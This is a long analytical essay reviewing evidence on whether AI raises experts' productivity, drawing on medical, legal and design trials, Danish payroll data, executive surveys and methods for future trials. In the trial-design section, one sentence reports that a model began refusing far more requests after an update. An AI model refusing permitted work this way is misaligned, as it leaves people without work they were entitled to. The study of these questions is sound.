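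The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included events such as a return visit with the same symptoms, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But after adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The interval around that estimate runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

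The adjustment probably reverses the direction of the result in Kenya because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group, while another had 24 and 329. Suppose AI cuts failures from 1% to 0.8% at an easy clinic and from 4% to 3.2% at a hard one. If 70% of the AI group's patients go to the hard clinic, but only 40% of the control group's do, the overall failure rate is 2.5% with AI and 2.2% without it, even though AI helped at both clinics.

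One reason better notes might not lead to healthier patients is that the notes can improve more than the care does. Clinical officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into the record, so a reviewer might see a better plan even though the patient received much the same treatment. For example, the trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly.

Officers also often ignored good advice. When the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, it rated 92% of the assistant's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and not at all in 23%. The panel judged 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it to be unjustified.

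About 98% of patients in the control group avoided treatment failure, so even a perfect assistant could have helped only about one patient in 50. Some failures also depend on what happens after the visit, such as whether the patient takes the medicine.

The trial was big enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but few medical interventions work that well. Detecting a fall of a fifth, from 2% to 1.6%, would take more than 50,000 patients with this design, by the standard formula. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients. The AI group had 14 such events and the control group had 17, far too few to show whether the assistant prevents or causes serious harm.

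The trial rules out a very large benefit, but its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Even five fewer, near the middle of that range, would be well worth having from a tool that cost four cents per patient to run.

### Law students with two kinds of assistant

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI in legal analysis, in which law students used GPT-4. They worked 12% to 32% faster with it, depending on the task (Legal Futures, *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*), but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

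*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer tools in October 2024. One was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The other was vLex's Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. Each of 127 law students did six tasks, two with each tool and two without AI. Graders who didn't know which tool a student had used scored the work.

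Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists the tasks on which each tool improved quality:

| Task | o1-preview | Vincent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal memo | Better | Better |
| Analysis of a complaint | Better | Better |
| Motion to consolidate | Better | Better |
| Persuasive letter | Better | No clear change |
| Email to a client | No clear change | Better |
| Non-disclosure agreement | No clear change | No clear change |

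On tasks where the tools improved quality, o1-preview raised it by 10% to 28% and Vincent by 8% to 15%, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025). Both tools also saved time on five of the six tasks, with savings of 12% to 28% for o1-preview and 14% to 37% for Vincent.

The gains were mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also improved the legal analysis on three tasks. Neither tool consistently made the work more accurate, and Vincent made it less accurate on one task. The graders found 11 invented facts in work done with o1-preview, three in work done with Vincent and four in work done without AI.

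Schwarcz and colleagues also report that AI raised productivity by 50% to 130% on five of the tasks. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), defines productivity as the quality score divided by the minutes students reported spending. Quality was scored from 1 to 7, so a rise from 4 to 5 counts as 25% more output. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same improvement would count as 33%, so the percentages depend partly on the choice of scale.

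The working paper, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, reported gains of up to 140% for o1-preview, but the averages for time and quality don't produce gains this large either. Even if the tool's biggest improvement in quality and its biggest time saving had come on the same task, dividing average quality by average time, both relative to working without the tool, would give 1.28 / 0.72 ≈ 1.78, a gain of 78%.

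The likely reason is that the researchers calculated productivity for each student and then averaged it, which gives a lot of weight to anyone who finishes very fast. Suppose two students each take 100 minutes without AI, and with AI one takes 30 minutes and the other 114. Their average time falls by 28%, but their average output per minute rises by 110%. A law firm that wants to know how many hours it would save should use the time figures. (vLex, naturally, has advertised the productivity ones.)

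### What the students can and can't show

The students were in at least their second year, and the tasks were typical of a lawyer's first years in practice. The students were competent, but few could have done the work as well as an experienced lawyer, who might also draft a routine motion in a fraction of the time. An experienced lawyer therefore has less time to save, by the earlier calculation for checking drafts.

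In the trial with GPT-4, on the tasks where AI was most useful, it improved the work of weaker law students much more than that of stronger ones, but saved everyone about the same share of time. If that pattern extends to senior lawyers, they should expect to save time but see little improvement in quality. In the patent trial, whose subjects were practising lawyers, the quality of juniors' work also improved more than that of seniors' work. But applying the student results to partners is a big extrapolation, because partners differ from students far more than strong students differ from weak ones.

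An experienced lawyer would probably also have caught more of the 11 invented facts. That would have improved the work but reduced the time saved.

Newer tools may do better. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI raised overall performance by nearly 60% in the later Minnesota trial, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A narrower tool improved both speed and accuracy in a randomised trial described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). The tool highlighted relevant passages and cited its sources for people reviewing debt-collection cases that the defendant had never answered. The researchers believe this may be the first legal trial to find meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy. They also cite an experiment with 206 law students in which highlights cut the time to read a complaint by 30% with no measured loss of quality,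 while AI summaries alone saved no time and didn't improve the work. Highlights are probably more useful than summaries because they show the reader the original words.

All of these legal results measure process rather than final outcomes, such as whether the client won the case or the contract held up in a dispute. A complaint can be clear, well organised and professional and still fail. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) mentions evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often than others. Many AI-assisted complaints come from people without a lawyer, who may have weaker cases to begin with, so AI may not be the cause.

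### Designers and product managers

In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) tested Figma Make, which turns written instructions into a working prototype of an app or website. All four researchers work for Figma, though an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. The participants were 50 professional designers and 50 product managers, who plan products and work with designers. Half of each group, chosen at random, used the tool.

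Everyone had to alter a social media app to match a picture of the finished design. They made a dark version, added an item to a menu, and built a comment panel that opens when someone clicks an icon. Across both groups, people with AI were about 20% faster, but the average hides a large difference:

| Time saved with AI (minutes:seconds) | Designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|
| Dark version | 1:21 slower (could be chance) | 3:13 (could be chance) |
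| Menu item | 1:10 (could be chance) | 4:34 |
| Comment panel | 7:41 | 15:00 |
| All three tasks | 7:30 (borderline) | 22:46 |

The designers' total saving of 7 minutes 30 seconds, or 17%, is only just statistically significant. In a second calculation in the same paper, the saving is about three minutes, which could easily be chance, and the researchers conclude that the designers had no significant saving overall. The tool did cut their time on the comment panel by 26%. It helped them only there, probably because the two simpler tasks took them about eight minutes each, which left little time to save by writing instructions and waiting for a result.

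These times leave out anyone who didn't finish. With AI, product managers were 38 percentage points more likely to complete the comment panel. The extra finishers were probably among the slower people, so the times may understate how much the tool helped managers. Designers were slightly less likely to finish the two simpler tasks with AI. That could be chance, but if those who struggled with the tool didn't finish, the times overstate how much it helped designers.

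The participants also knew exactly what the result should look like. Professional designers spend much of their time deciding what to make and getting others to agree to it, and the trial doesn't show whether AI speeds that up.

### Simulated tasks and ordinary work

The most striking time saving from AI scribes was in a simulation study, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*. Primary care providers spent 36.3% of a visit on documentation without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a reduction of 69%. But the visits were not significantly shorter overall, and providers spent extra time reviewing and editing the notes.

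AI doesn't always save time in simulations. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 eye doctors wrote documents for six invented patients. Doctors who edited AI drafts took about a minute less on discharge summaries and almost a minute more on referrals, but both differences could be due to chance. A referral took only about three minutes to write without AI, so reading and correcting a draft may have been slower. The edited documents were generally better than those written without AI, while the unedited AI drafts were the worst.

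| Setting | Work covered | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated primary care visits | Documentation | 69% less of the visit |
| Law students | Set tasks | 12–37% less on five of six tasks |
| Professional designers | Set tasks | 17% less (borderline) |
| Kyoto, invented patients | Summaries; referrals | 13% less; 31% more (both could be chance) |
| Emergency department | Notes in visits with the scribe | 28% less |
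| Singapore clinic | Notes in visits with the scribe | 15% less |
| Trial of two scribes | All notes | 9.5% less; 1.7% less (could be chance) |
| Five American health systems | All documentation | 10% less |

The savings are generally smaller in ordinary work, and smallest when the average includes visits where doctors didn't use the scribe. Low use explains part of the gap. If doctors save 28% on each note but use the scribe for only a third of their notes, they save about 9% overall, close to the results for Nabla and the five health systems. The emergency department figure comes from *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a non-randomised comparison of visits with and without a scribe.

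But low use can't explain the gap between these savings and the 69%. At the five health systems, even clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes per eight scheduled hours, still only 16% of their documentation time. One reason may be that real doctors already had other ways to save time. Before the Wisconsin trial, 85% of the clinicians used templates for their notes and 59% used the dictation program Fluency Direct, so the AI had to improve on those. Real patients may also have longer histories and more complaints than simulated ones, which would leave more for the doctor to add and correct.

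Even when doctors save time on notes for real patients, they see only slightly more patients. At the five health systems, the 10% cut in documentation time came with 1.7% more visits, worth about $167 a month in extra billing per clinician. None of the five had required clinicians with a scribe to book more patients.

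## Whether the gains show up in firms and national statistics

If AI makes experts much more productive, their employers should eventually sell more, pay them more or need fewer hours of their work. Researchers can look for these changes in company accounts, payroll records and national statistics instead of relying on workers' guesses about how much time they saved. But a gain that matters a lot to the people who get it can be too small to see in a national total.

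### How a real gain can stay invisible

Suppose 10% of a country's wages go to people whom AI makes 20% more productive. Total output rises by about 2% (0.10 × 20%). If the gain arrives over five years, it adds about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6% a year since, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025). That growth rate varies from year to year by more than 0.4 points, so AI's effect would be very hard to pick out.

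National statistics can rule out a tenfold productivity gain for a large group of workers long before they can confirm a 20% gain. If AI made people who work 10% of the country's hours ten times as productive, and demand for their work stayed the same, they would finish it in a tenth of the time. The country would then need only 91 hours of work for every 100 it needed before, so output per hour would rise by about 10%. Spread over three years, that rise would roughly triple the recent growth rate.

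Some real gains also don't show up in the statistics. If a salaried lawyer finishes early and goes home, the recorded hours may not change. If the lawyer instead spends the time improving a contract without charging more, the firm's revenue doesn't change.

### Danish payroll records

The most detailed study of pay and hours comes from Denmark. In late 2023 and late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including software developers, legal professionals, accountants and journalists. About 25,000 people in 7,000 workplaces completed the second survey, and they linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out.

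They used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with similar workers who didn't use chatbots. The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the confidence intervals rule out effects larger than 2%. The first version of the paper, from May 2025, ruled out effects above 1%, as FlowingData (2025) noted. The researchers found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, or among people who used chatbots daily or reported large gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff didn't change their hiring or wage bills either.

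Chatbots saved workers about 3% of their time on average, according to Rowe's *Study* (2025), a news report on the first version. That is 72 minutes in a 40-hour week. Employers would have to pass on two-thirds of the saving to raise pay by 2%, and few give raises because a tool saves workers an hour. So the finding on pay is roughly what one would expect even if the time saving was real.

Pay and hours are also indirect measures of productivity. Humlum and Vestergaard had companies' financial data only up to 2022, so they couldn't check whether workplaces with chatbots produced more.

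In the surveys, about 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work, and fewer than 10% said they took longer breaks or more leisure. AI had created some of those tasks. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or making sure its use followed the rules, and another 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Teachers, for example, now had to detect AI-written homework. Among teachers who had never used chatbots, one in ten had extra work because of them.

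Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers', but they were too few to raise the average. People often change jobs for better pay anyway, so chatbots may not explain the faster growth.

Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings rose after ChatGPT's release in occupations where language models can do more of the work. This may not contradict the Danish result, because their study compared occupations rather than users and non-users. Comparing occupations can mislead. Humlum and Vestergaard found that young Danes lost jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no more so at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, so something else was probably responsible. But the Danish method would miss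 any effect that was the same for users and non-users.

The Danish records are good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 didn't change professionals' pay or hours much. They are very weak evidence about the tools of 2026, because they end before interactive coding agents became common.

### What 90% of executives said

The headline figure in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Fortune credits the study to the Atlanta Federal Reserve, which carried it out with the Bank of England, the German central bank and several universities. The researchers surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026.

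Executives reported how AI had affected the volume of sales per employee in their business over the past three years. They could choose a rise or fall of more than 5%, a rise or fall of less than 5%, or no impact. On average, 89% chose no impact.

That figure includes the 31% of firms in the sample that don't use AI. If all of those firms answered "no impact", as they presumably did, then about 84% of the firms that use AI gave the same answer. The survey also counted robots and autonomous vehicles as AI, and only 41% of firms were using language models to generate text.

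Sales per employee is a blunt measure of whether AI helps experts. If programmers make up 5% of a company's staff and get 20% more done, the company's output rises by about 1%, and an executive could reasonably call that no impact. Even then, sales rise only if the extra code leads customers to buy more.

Yotzov and colleagues counted answers reporting small effects as 2.5% and large ones as 7.5%, and estimated that AI had raised sales per employee by an average of 0.29% over three years. The executives expected a further 1.4% on average over the next three, although 60% of them expected no effect. Their past forecasts of their own sales have been fairly good, but they have no such record of predicting AI's effects.

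In a second survey, finance executives reported a larger productivity gain from AI than their other answers implied. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 executives how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, and the average answer was 1.8%. The survey also asked how much AI had changed the firm's revenue and number of employees. Subtracting the change in employees from the change in revenue gives a gain of only 0.6%. The median firm had no gain on either measure.

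Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects delayed sales and quality improvements that customers haven't yet paid for. The executives expected the gain implied by revenue and staffing to reach 1.8% in 2026, the same gain they said they had already achieved in 2025, which fits a delay of about a year. But they may also have overestimated their gain, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. Both explanations fit the 2025 answers, and only actual sales in 2026 can help distinguish them.

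Some research on firms is more positive. The consultancy Cebr (2026) cites a Bank for International Settlements study of more than 12,000 European and American firms, which suggests that adopting AI raises revenue per employee. Any such study has difficulty isolating the effect of AI because productive firms are more likely to adopt it in the first place, as Yotzov and colleagues found in Britain.

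### Do 95% of AI projects bring no return?

This claim comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by MIT's Project NANDA. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. They relied mainly on what people told them rather than on company accounts.

The figure concerns AI tools that companies build or buy for a particular task. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use successfully, meaning that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

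So most of the 95% are organisations that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, one in four succeeded (5 / 20). The popular claim that 95% of pilots fail doesn't follow from these numbers. A success rate of 25% is still poor, but many new projects in large companies fail for reasons that have little to do with the technology.

General-purpose chatbots, which are much closer to what most professionals use, did better, with about 40% of organisations having deployed one. The report concluded that chatbots mainly helped individuals and did little for profits, which is compatible with a real gain for experts. Because the sample was small and came partly from conferences, the 95% figure supports only the conclusion that few companies had made a specialised AI tool pay off by mid-2025.

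### The dispute over American productivity

Jason Furman, who was chief economic adviser to President Obama, thinks AI is beginning to raise American productivity a little, though in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) he calls the signs "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. Like the Goldman Sachs calculation for 2025, these figures measure the effect of spending on AI, not of using it.

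In July 2026 Furman said American output per hour had grown 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, according to 冯's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (2026), a Chinese news report. He thought AI might have contributed about 0.5 percentage points in total, which would be roughly one-thirtieth of the 14% or so that output per hour grew.

Furman used to run the Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he argues that about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did. That would make them about 3.5 times as productive on old tasks, though his estimate is an untested judgement. Economists are such a small part of the workforce that even a gain of this size for all of them would barely affect the national figures.

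Other economists already see a large effect. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that one Stanford scholar thinks the economy is starting to realize the gains from AI. The headline says productivity doubled in 2025, but it must mean the growth rate, since output per hour would take about 30 years to double even at the 1947–2007 pace.

In the same article, Stephen Brown of Capital Economics points out that output in the information and communications technology sector rose in the third quarter of 2025 although its employment fell. Brown accepts that earlier job cuts were probably a correction for overhiring in the pandemic, but thinks AI explains why the cuts continued during a boom. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, said that companies are still correcting for overhiring and using AI as an excuse. Output per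 worker would rise in either case, because a company that dismisses people it never needed also produces more per person.

Most of the recent rise in productivity growth came before generative AI spread, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff. This timing weakens the case that AI caused the rise, and Fortune mentions remote work as another possible cause. The Federal Reserve staff call AI's effect on national productivity small so far, though they think large and lasting effects are likely.

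If AI were driving productivity, growth should also have sped up in 2026, as the tools improved and more people used them. Mihov says it slowed, but Furman said in the same month that it had recently picked up slightly. Economists can disagree about this because short-term productivity figures are noisy, and their disagreement suggests that any effect of AI is still modest.

The lowest well-known forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He expects AI to raise American total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and equipment can't explain, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Like Anthropic's estimate of 17%, his forecast uses Hulten's theorem, by which saving 13% of the cost of 5% of all work would raise productivity by about 0.65%. Baslandze and colleagues report that Aghion and Bunel, using a framework similar to Acemoglu's, get between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage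 points a year. Economists who use this approach therefore disagree mostly about how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each.

Furman's estimate of 0.5 points is already three-quarters of Acemoglu's maximum for a whole decade. The two aren't strictly comparable, because output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment. But if Furman is roughly right, Acemoglu's forecast is probably too low. It also predates coding agents, so it probably understates how much work AI can affect.

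### Gains that arrive late

Optimists can point out that earlier technologies also took a long time to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth sped up in the following decade.

Electricity took longer to raise productivity, and Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, retells the economic historian Paul David's explanation. Factories had been laid out around a large central engine, which drove the machines through belts. Electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but manufacturers had to be willing to redesign the building and the work. By this argument, giving a lawyer a chatbot without changing how the firm drafts, reviews and bills is like putting an electric motor in the old engine room. The weak-link model leads to a similar conclusion, since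 reorganising is often the only way to speed up the slowest step.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson add that productivity can appear to fall before it rises, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the New York Fed, applies the idea to AI. Suppose 100 people produce 100 units a year, and their firm assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 95 and measured productivity falls by 5%, because the statistics don't count the value of the redesign. If the redesign makes everyone 10% more productive and the five then return to their old jobs, output rises to 110.

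Furman thinks some firms are in this dip now. He says most others haven't yet used AI on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot.

The Danish survey only partly supports the J-curve. The work of fitting AI into a workplace is mostly done once, so the time spent on it should eventually be freed up, but checking AI's output continues for as long as people use the tool. If checking is most of the extra work, productivity won't rebound as the J-curve predicts unless the tools become reliable enough to need less checking.

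If the gains are only delayed, firms that reorganised around AI in 2023 or 2024 should by now be pulling ahead of similar firms that didn't. If they still haven't after several more years, delay becomes a poor explanation. The Danish workplaces that did most to promote chatbots showed no change in employment or wage bills by the end of 2024, but that was early, and nobody has yet checked their output.

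Finance executives expected their revenue and staffing to show a productivity gain of 1.8% in 2026. If the figure is 0.6% again, and the executives again report a much larger gain and expect sales to follow the next year, the discrepancy will look more like a misjudgment of the gain than a delay in sales.

Computers and electricity are also a biased sample of new technologies, because people remember them for the productivity gains they eventually brought and forget technologies that brought none. Many of those failures must have started slowly too, so a slow start is weak evidence that AI will bring similar gains.

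The delay should also be shorter this time, because firms can start using AI with a subscription and don't need a new building. The software company that set out to double its pull requests handed most of its code review to AI within a year. Large hospitals and law firms may take much longer, but a freelance translator or solo lawyer has very little to reorganise. If AI makes them much more productive, the gain should show in their finished work within a year or two.

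## Which studies would settle the question

The three positions predict different results for experts who use current AI tools, so good enough studies could tell them apart.

| | The gain is real and large | The value is mainly hype | The gain is real but the rest of the job limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | Much less, even with checking and repair | About the same once checking and repair count | Much less on some tasks |
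| Finished output | Rises almost as much as speed | Barely rises | Rises much less than speed |
| Quality, judged blind | As good or better | Worse, unless experts spend the saved time on repairs | As good, if reviewers can keep up |
| Firm results | Clear gains within a year or two | Costs rise but sales don't | Small gains until firms speed up the slowest steps |
| Finding that would count heavily against it | Experts who use the tools freely for a year finish less than 10% more work | In several trials, experts finish at least 30% more work of equal quality | Finished output rises as fast as task speed at firms that changed nothing else |

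The 10% and 30% thresholds are judgement calls. To settle the question, a study has to measure the work people finish as well as the time each task takes, because individual tasks would be much faster whether the overall productivity gain was large or was limited by the rest of the job.

The limited-gain position is the hardest to refute, because it can explain both impressive speedups and disappointing output. People who hold it should name the step that holds output back. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) does this with data from 718 firms. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but software output didn't rise to match. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions.

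The firms chose when to adopt the agents, so other changes may explain some of this. A stronger test would randomly assign teams to get AI, extra reviewers, both or neither. If review limits how much software teams release, teams with both should release much more than teams with AI alone.

### Randomise tasks, people or teams?

Randomising tasks, as METR did, gives precise results because it compares each person's work with AI to the same person's work without it. Randomising people also captures benefits that carry over between tasks, but it requires a much larger sample because some experts are far faster than others.

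Both methods can mislead when people work together. Suppose AI saves one programmer five hours a week, but a colleague without AI loses three hours reviewing the extra code. Comparing the two programmers would suggest that AI saves eight hours a week, but together they gained only two. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends choosing what to randomise according to how participants affect one another.

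Randomising whole teams avoids this mistake, but a firm with 800 programmers in teams of eight has only 100 teams to compare. De Stefano and Oseguera (2026), in *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, have registered a trial in which people work either alone or in teams, with or without AI. The trial could show whether a gain seen in individuals also appears in teams.

The deciding study should randomise teams wherever people review each other's work. For translators and solo lawyers, randomising individuals is enough.

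### Withhold the tool or encourage its use?

Withholding AI from some people gives the clearest comparison, but the keenest users refuse to take part, as METR found in its second trial. Other people take part but use AI when they have been told not to. Lippens and Van der Linden (2026), in *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work*, planned a trial with 307 people at the start of their careers and allowed for this by assigning 55% of them to the group without AI. They also planned to track when participants switched browser tabs or copied text.

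For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of language models. Their suggestions for dealing with cheating included restricted laptops and an amnesty at the end of the trial, when participants could admit without penalty that they had used AI.

In an encouragement design, everyone may use AI, but researchers randomly choose who gets encouragement to use it, such as training or a free licence. They then compare everyone who got the encouragement with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used AI.

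Researchers can estimate the gain among users as Cui and colleagues did for Copilot, by dividing the rise in average output by the rise in the share of people using AI. If a push to use AI raises that share from 40% to 60% and average output by 4%, the people it swayed gained about 20% on average (4% / 0.20), provided the push affected output only by getting them to use AI.

That 20% is the gain for people who use AI only if encouraged to. Enthusiasts use AI in both groups, so the comparison doesn't measure their gain. It is probably more than 20%, since they needed no persuading. To measure it, researchers have to get some enthusiasts to go without AI for a while.

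The calculation also fails if the push helps people in some way other than getting them to use AI. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an exam with no AI, optional AI, or optional AI and about ten minutes of training. Compared with optional AI alone, the training raised use from 26% to 41% and grades by 0.27 points, or about a third of a letter grade. If it worked only by persuading more students to use AI, the extra 15% who used it gained 1.8 points (0.27 / 0.15), or about two letter grades, which is hard to believe. If it instead helped all the trained users equally, and using AI without training didn't raise grades, they gained about 0.66 points (0.27 / 0.41).

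Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that wider use of AI mattered more than better use, but their confidence intervals are wide. A firm that wants to measure the effect of AI separately from the effect of training should encourage its use without teaching anything, for example by offering a free licence.

Future trials that give participants a free licence should record which AI tools people use and for how long. In Anthropic's trial with social scientists, 39% of those given Claude Code used AI for robustness checks, compared with 28% of the control group. Dividing the 14% rise in new projects by that 11-point difference implies an absurd 127% gain among people who took up AI because of the licence. Some people probably switched from a chatbot to Claude Code, which researchers would not detect by asking only whether people use AI.

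Companies can also randomize access to a new tool with little extra effort. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that many companies introduce new tools in stages anyway. If a company chooses at random which teams go first, the others serve as a control group until their turn comes. But the comparison ends once everyone has the tool, which may be too soon to see any effect on the firm's results.

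### Which tasks, and what counts as a gain?

Giving every participant the same tasks prevents them from holding back the ones that suit AI. But these tasks are usually new to them, so experts can't use what they know about their own projects and clients. Letting experts choose their own tasks keeps the work realistic, but they may submit only tasks they wouldn't mind doing without AI. One compromise is to have them list all of next month's work, including the jobs they would hate to do without AI, before the tasks are randomly assigned to be done with or without it. Researchers can then at least count how many listed tasks are missing from the results.

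Hours are the easiest to measure. Counts of finished work are closer to what employers want, but people can inflate them. Value to the client is the hardest to measure but matters most, and it is the only measure that properly accounts for changes in which tasks people do. Researchers could show clients a month of work from each of two people and ask which they would pay more for.

The judges shouldn't know who used AI. The participants will know, and their expectations may affect how they work. AI output often has a recognisable style, so researchers should also ask the judges to guess which work involved it. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

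In Anthropic's study, a language-model grader gave higher marks to the work of researchers who had already adopted coding agents. Human judges would be more convincing, because a model may favour writing that resembles its own. A sample of each person's earlier work also helps. Lyttelton and Wilmers, who worked on the same study, asked participants at the start for an empirical paper from the previous six months.

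Time spent checking and fixing work can cancel the time AI saves. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes with AI instead of 60, but the worker needs ten extra minutes for revisions and a colleague needs five more for review. One in ten of these tasks also causes a mistake that takes an hour to fix, which adds six minutes on average. The extra work totals 21 minutes, so the 20-minute saving becomes a one-minute loss. Becker and colleagues counted the worker's time before and after review, which is better than most trials, but they didn't count the reviewer's time or later repairs. A study that could settle the question should count all of this time for at least six months after the work is finished.

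A trial that lasts a few weeks is easier to control, but it measures people's work while the tool is new to them and before their firm has reorganised around it. A year-long trial gives people time to get used to the tool and firms time to reorganise, but the tool will change during the trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing far more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If the tool changes for everyone at once, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the combined effect of several versions of the tool.

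Researchers should also register their analysis in advance, so they can't pick the most flattering result afterwards. If AI has no effect and a trial tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5% threshold for new causal claims, which would reduce that chance to about 10%. Researchers can't anticipate everything, such as programmers who start running five agents at once, but they can still analyse such surprises if they label the results as exploratory.

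### How many tasks?

The size of the trial depends on how much task times vary and how small an effect it has to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

tasks per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of log task time, and δ is the difference in average log time that the trial should detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%. Lippens and Van der Linden use the same two numbers.

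Suppose σ is 0.8. If a typical task takes an hour, about two-thirds of tasks take between 27 minutes and two and a quarter hours. A 10% difference in time is a δ of about 0.1, so the trial needs 16 × 0.64 / 0.01 = 1,024 tasks per group. METR's first trial had 246 tasks in total.

Larger effects need far fewer tasks:

| Time saved with AI | Tasks needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,024 |
| 20% | 206 |
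| 50% | 22 |

A small study can test the claim that AI doubles someone's speed, but finding out whether it produces a modest gain takes a larger one.

A trial needs fewer tasks if programmers can forecast accurately how long each one will take. The confidence interval in METR's first trial implies that σ was about 0.6 after adjusting for these forecasts. With that σ, 576 tasks per group would be enough. The stricter 0.5% threshold would raise the original 1,024 tasks per group to about 1,700.

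These figures treat every task as independent. If researchers randomise people instead of tasks, one slow worker contributes many slow tasks to the same group. The standard correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's task times. With 20 tasks each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 2,970 tasks from roughly 150 people. Randomising tasks removes most of this problem, but 2,000 tasks from 16 people would still be a poor guide to programmers in general, because AI may help those 16 much more or much less than it helps others.

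Encouragement designs need the largest samples. If the encouragement raises use by 20 percentage points, a 10% effect on users becomes a 2% difference between the groups, which takes 25 times as many tasks to detect as a 10% difference would. This is partly why the estimate from Cui and colleagues was so imprecise.

Even a very large trial covers only certain people, tasks and tools. A September 2026 blog post, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates what repeats of METR's first trial might find if results varied between settings as much as they do in medicine and economics. Tasks in a repeat could take anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. The width of that range comes mostly from the assumption that results vary as they do in those fields, because variation between trials can't be measured from one trial. Still, five medium-sized trials in different professions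 would probably settle more than one enormous trial of programmers.

### What researchers are trying instead

After its second trial, METR listed six alternatives to that design. Shorter, more intense trials with higher pay might bring back developers who refused to work without AI. Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop them from keeping particular tasks out of the trial, but METR expects this to deter even more developers and give less precise results. METR also plans to use questionnaires and records of how programmers use AI, which are cheap but share the weaknesses of other surveys and observational data. It will keep testing what agents can do alone, but those tests don't measure how much AI helps experts.

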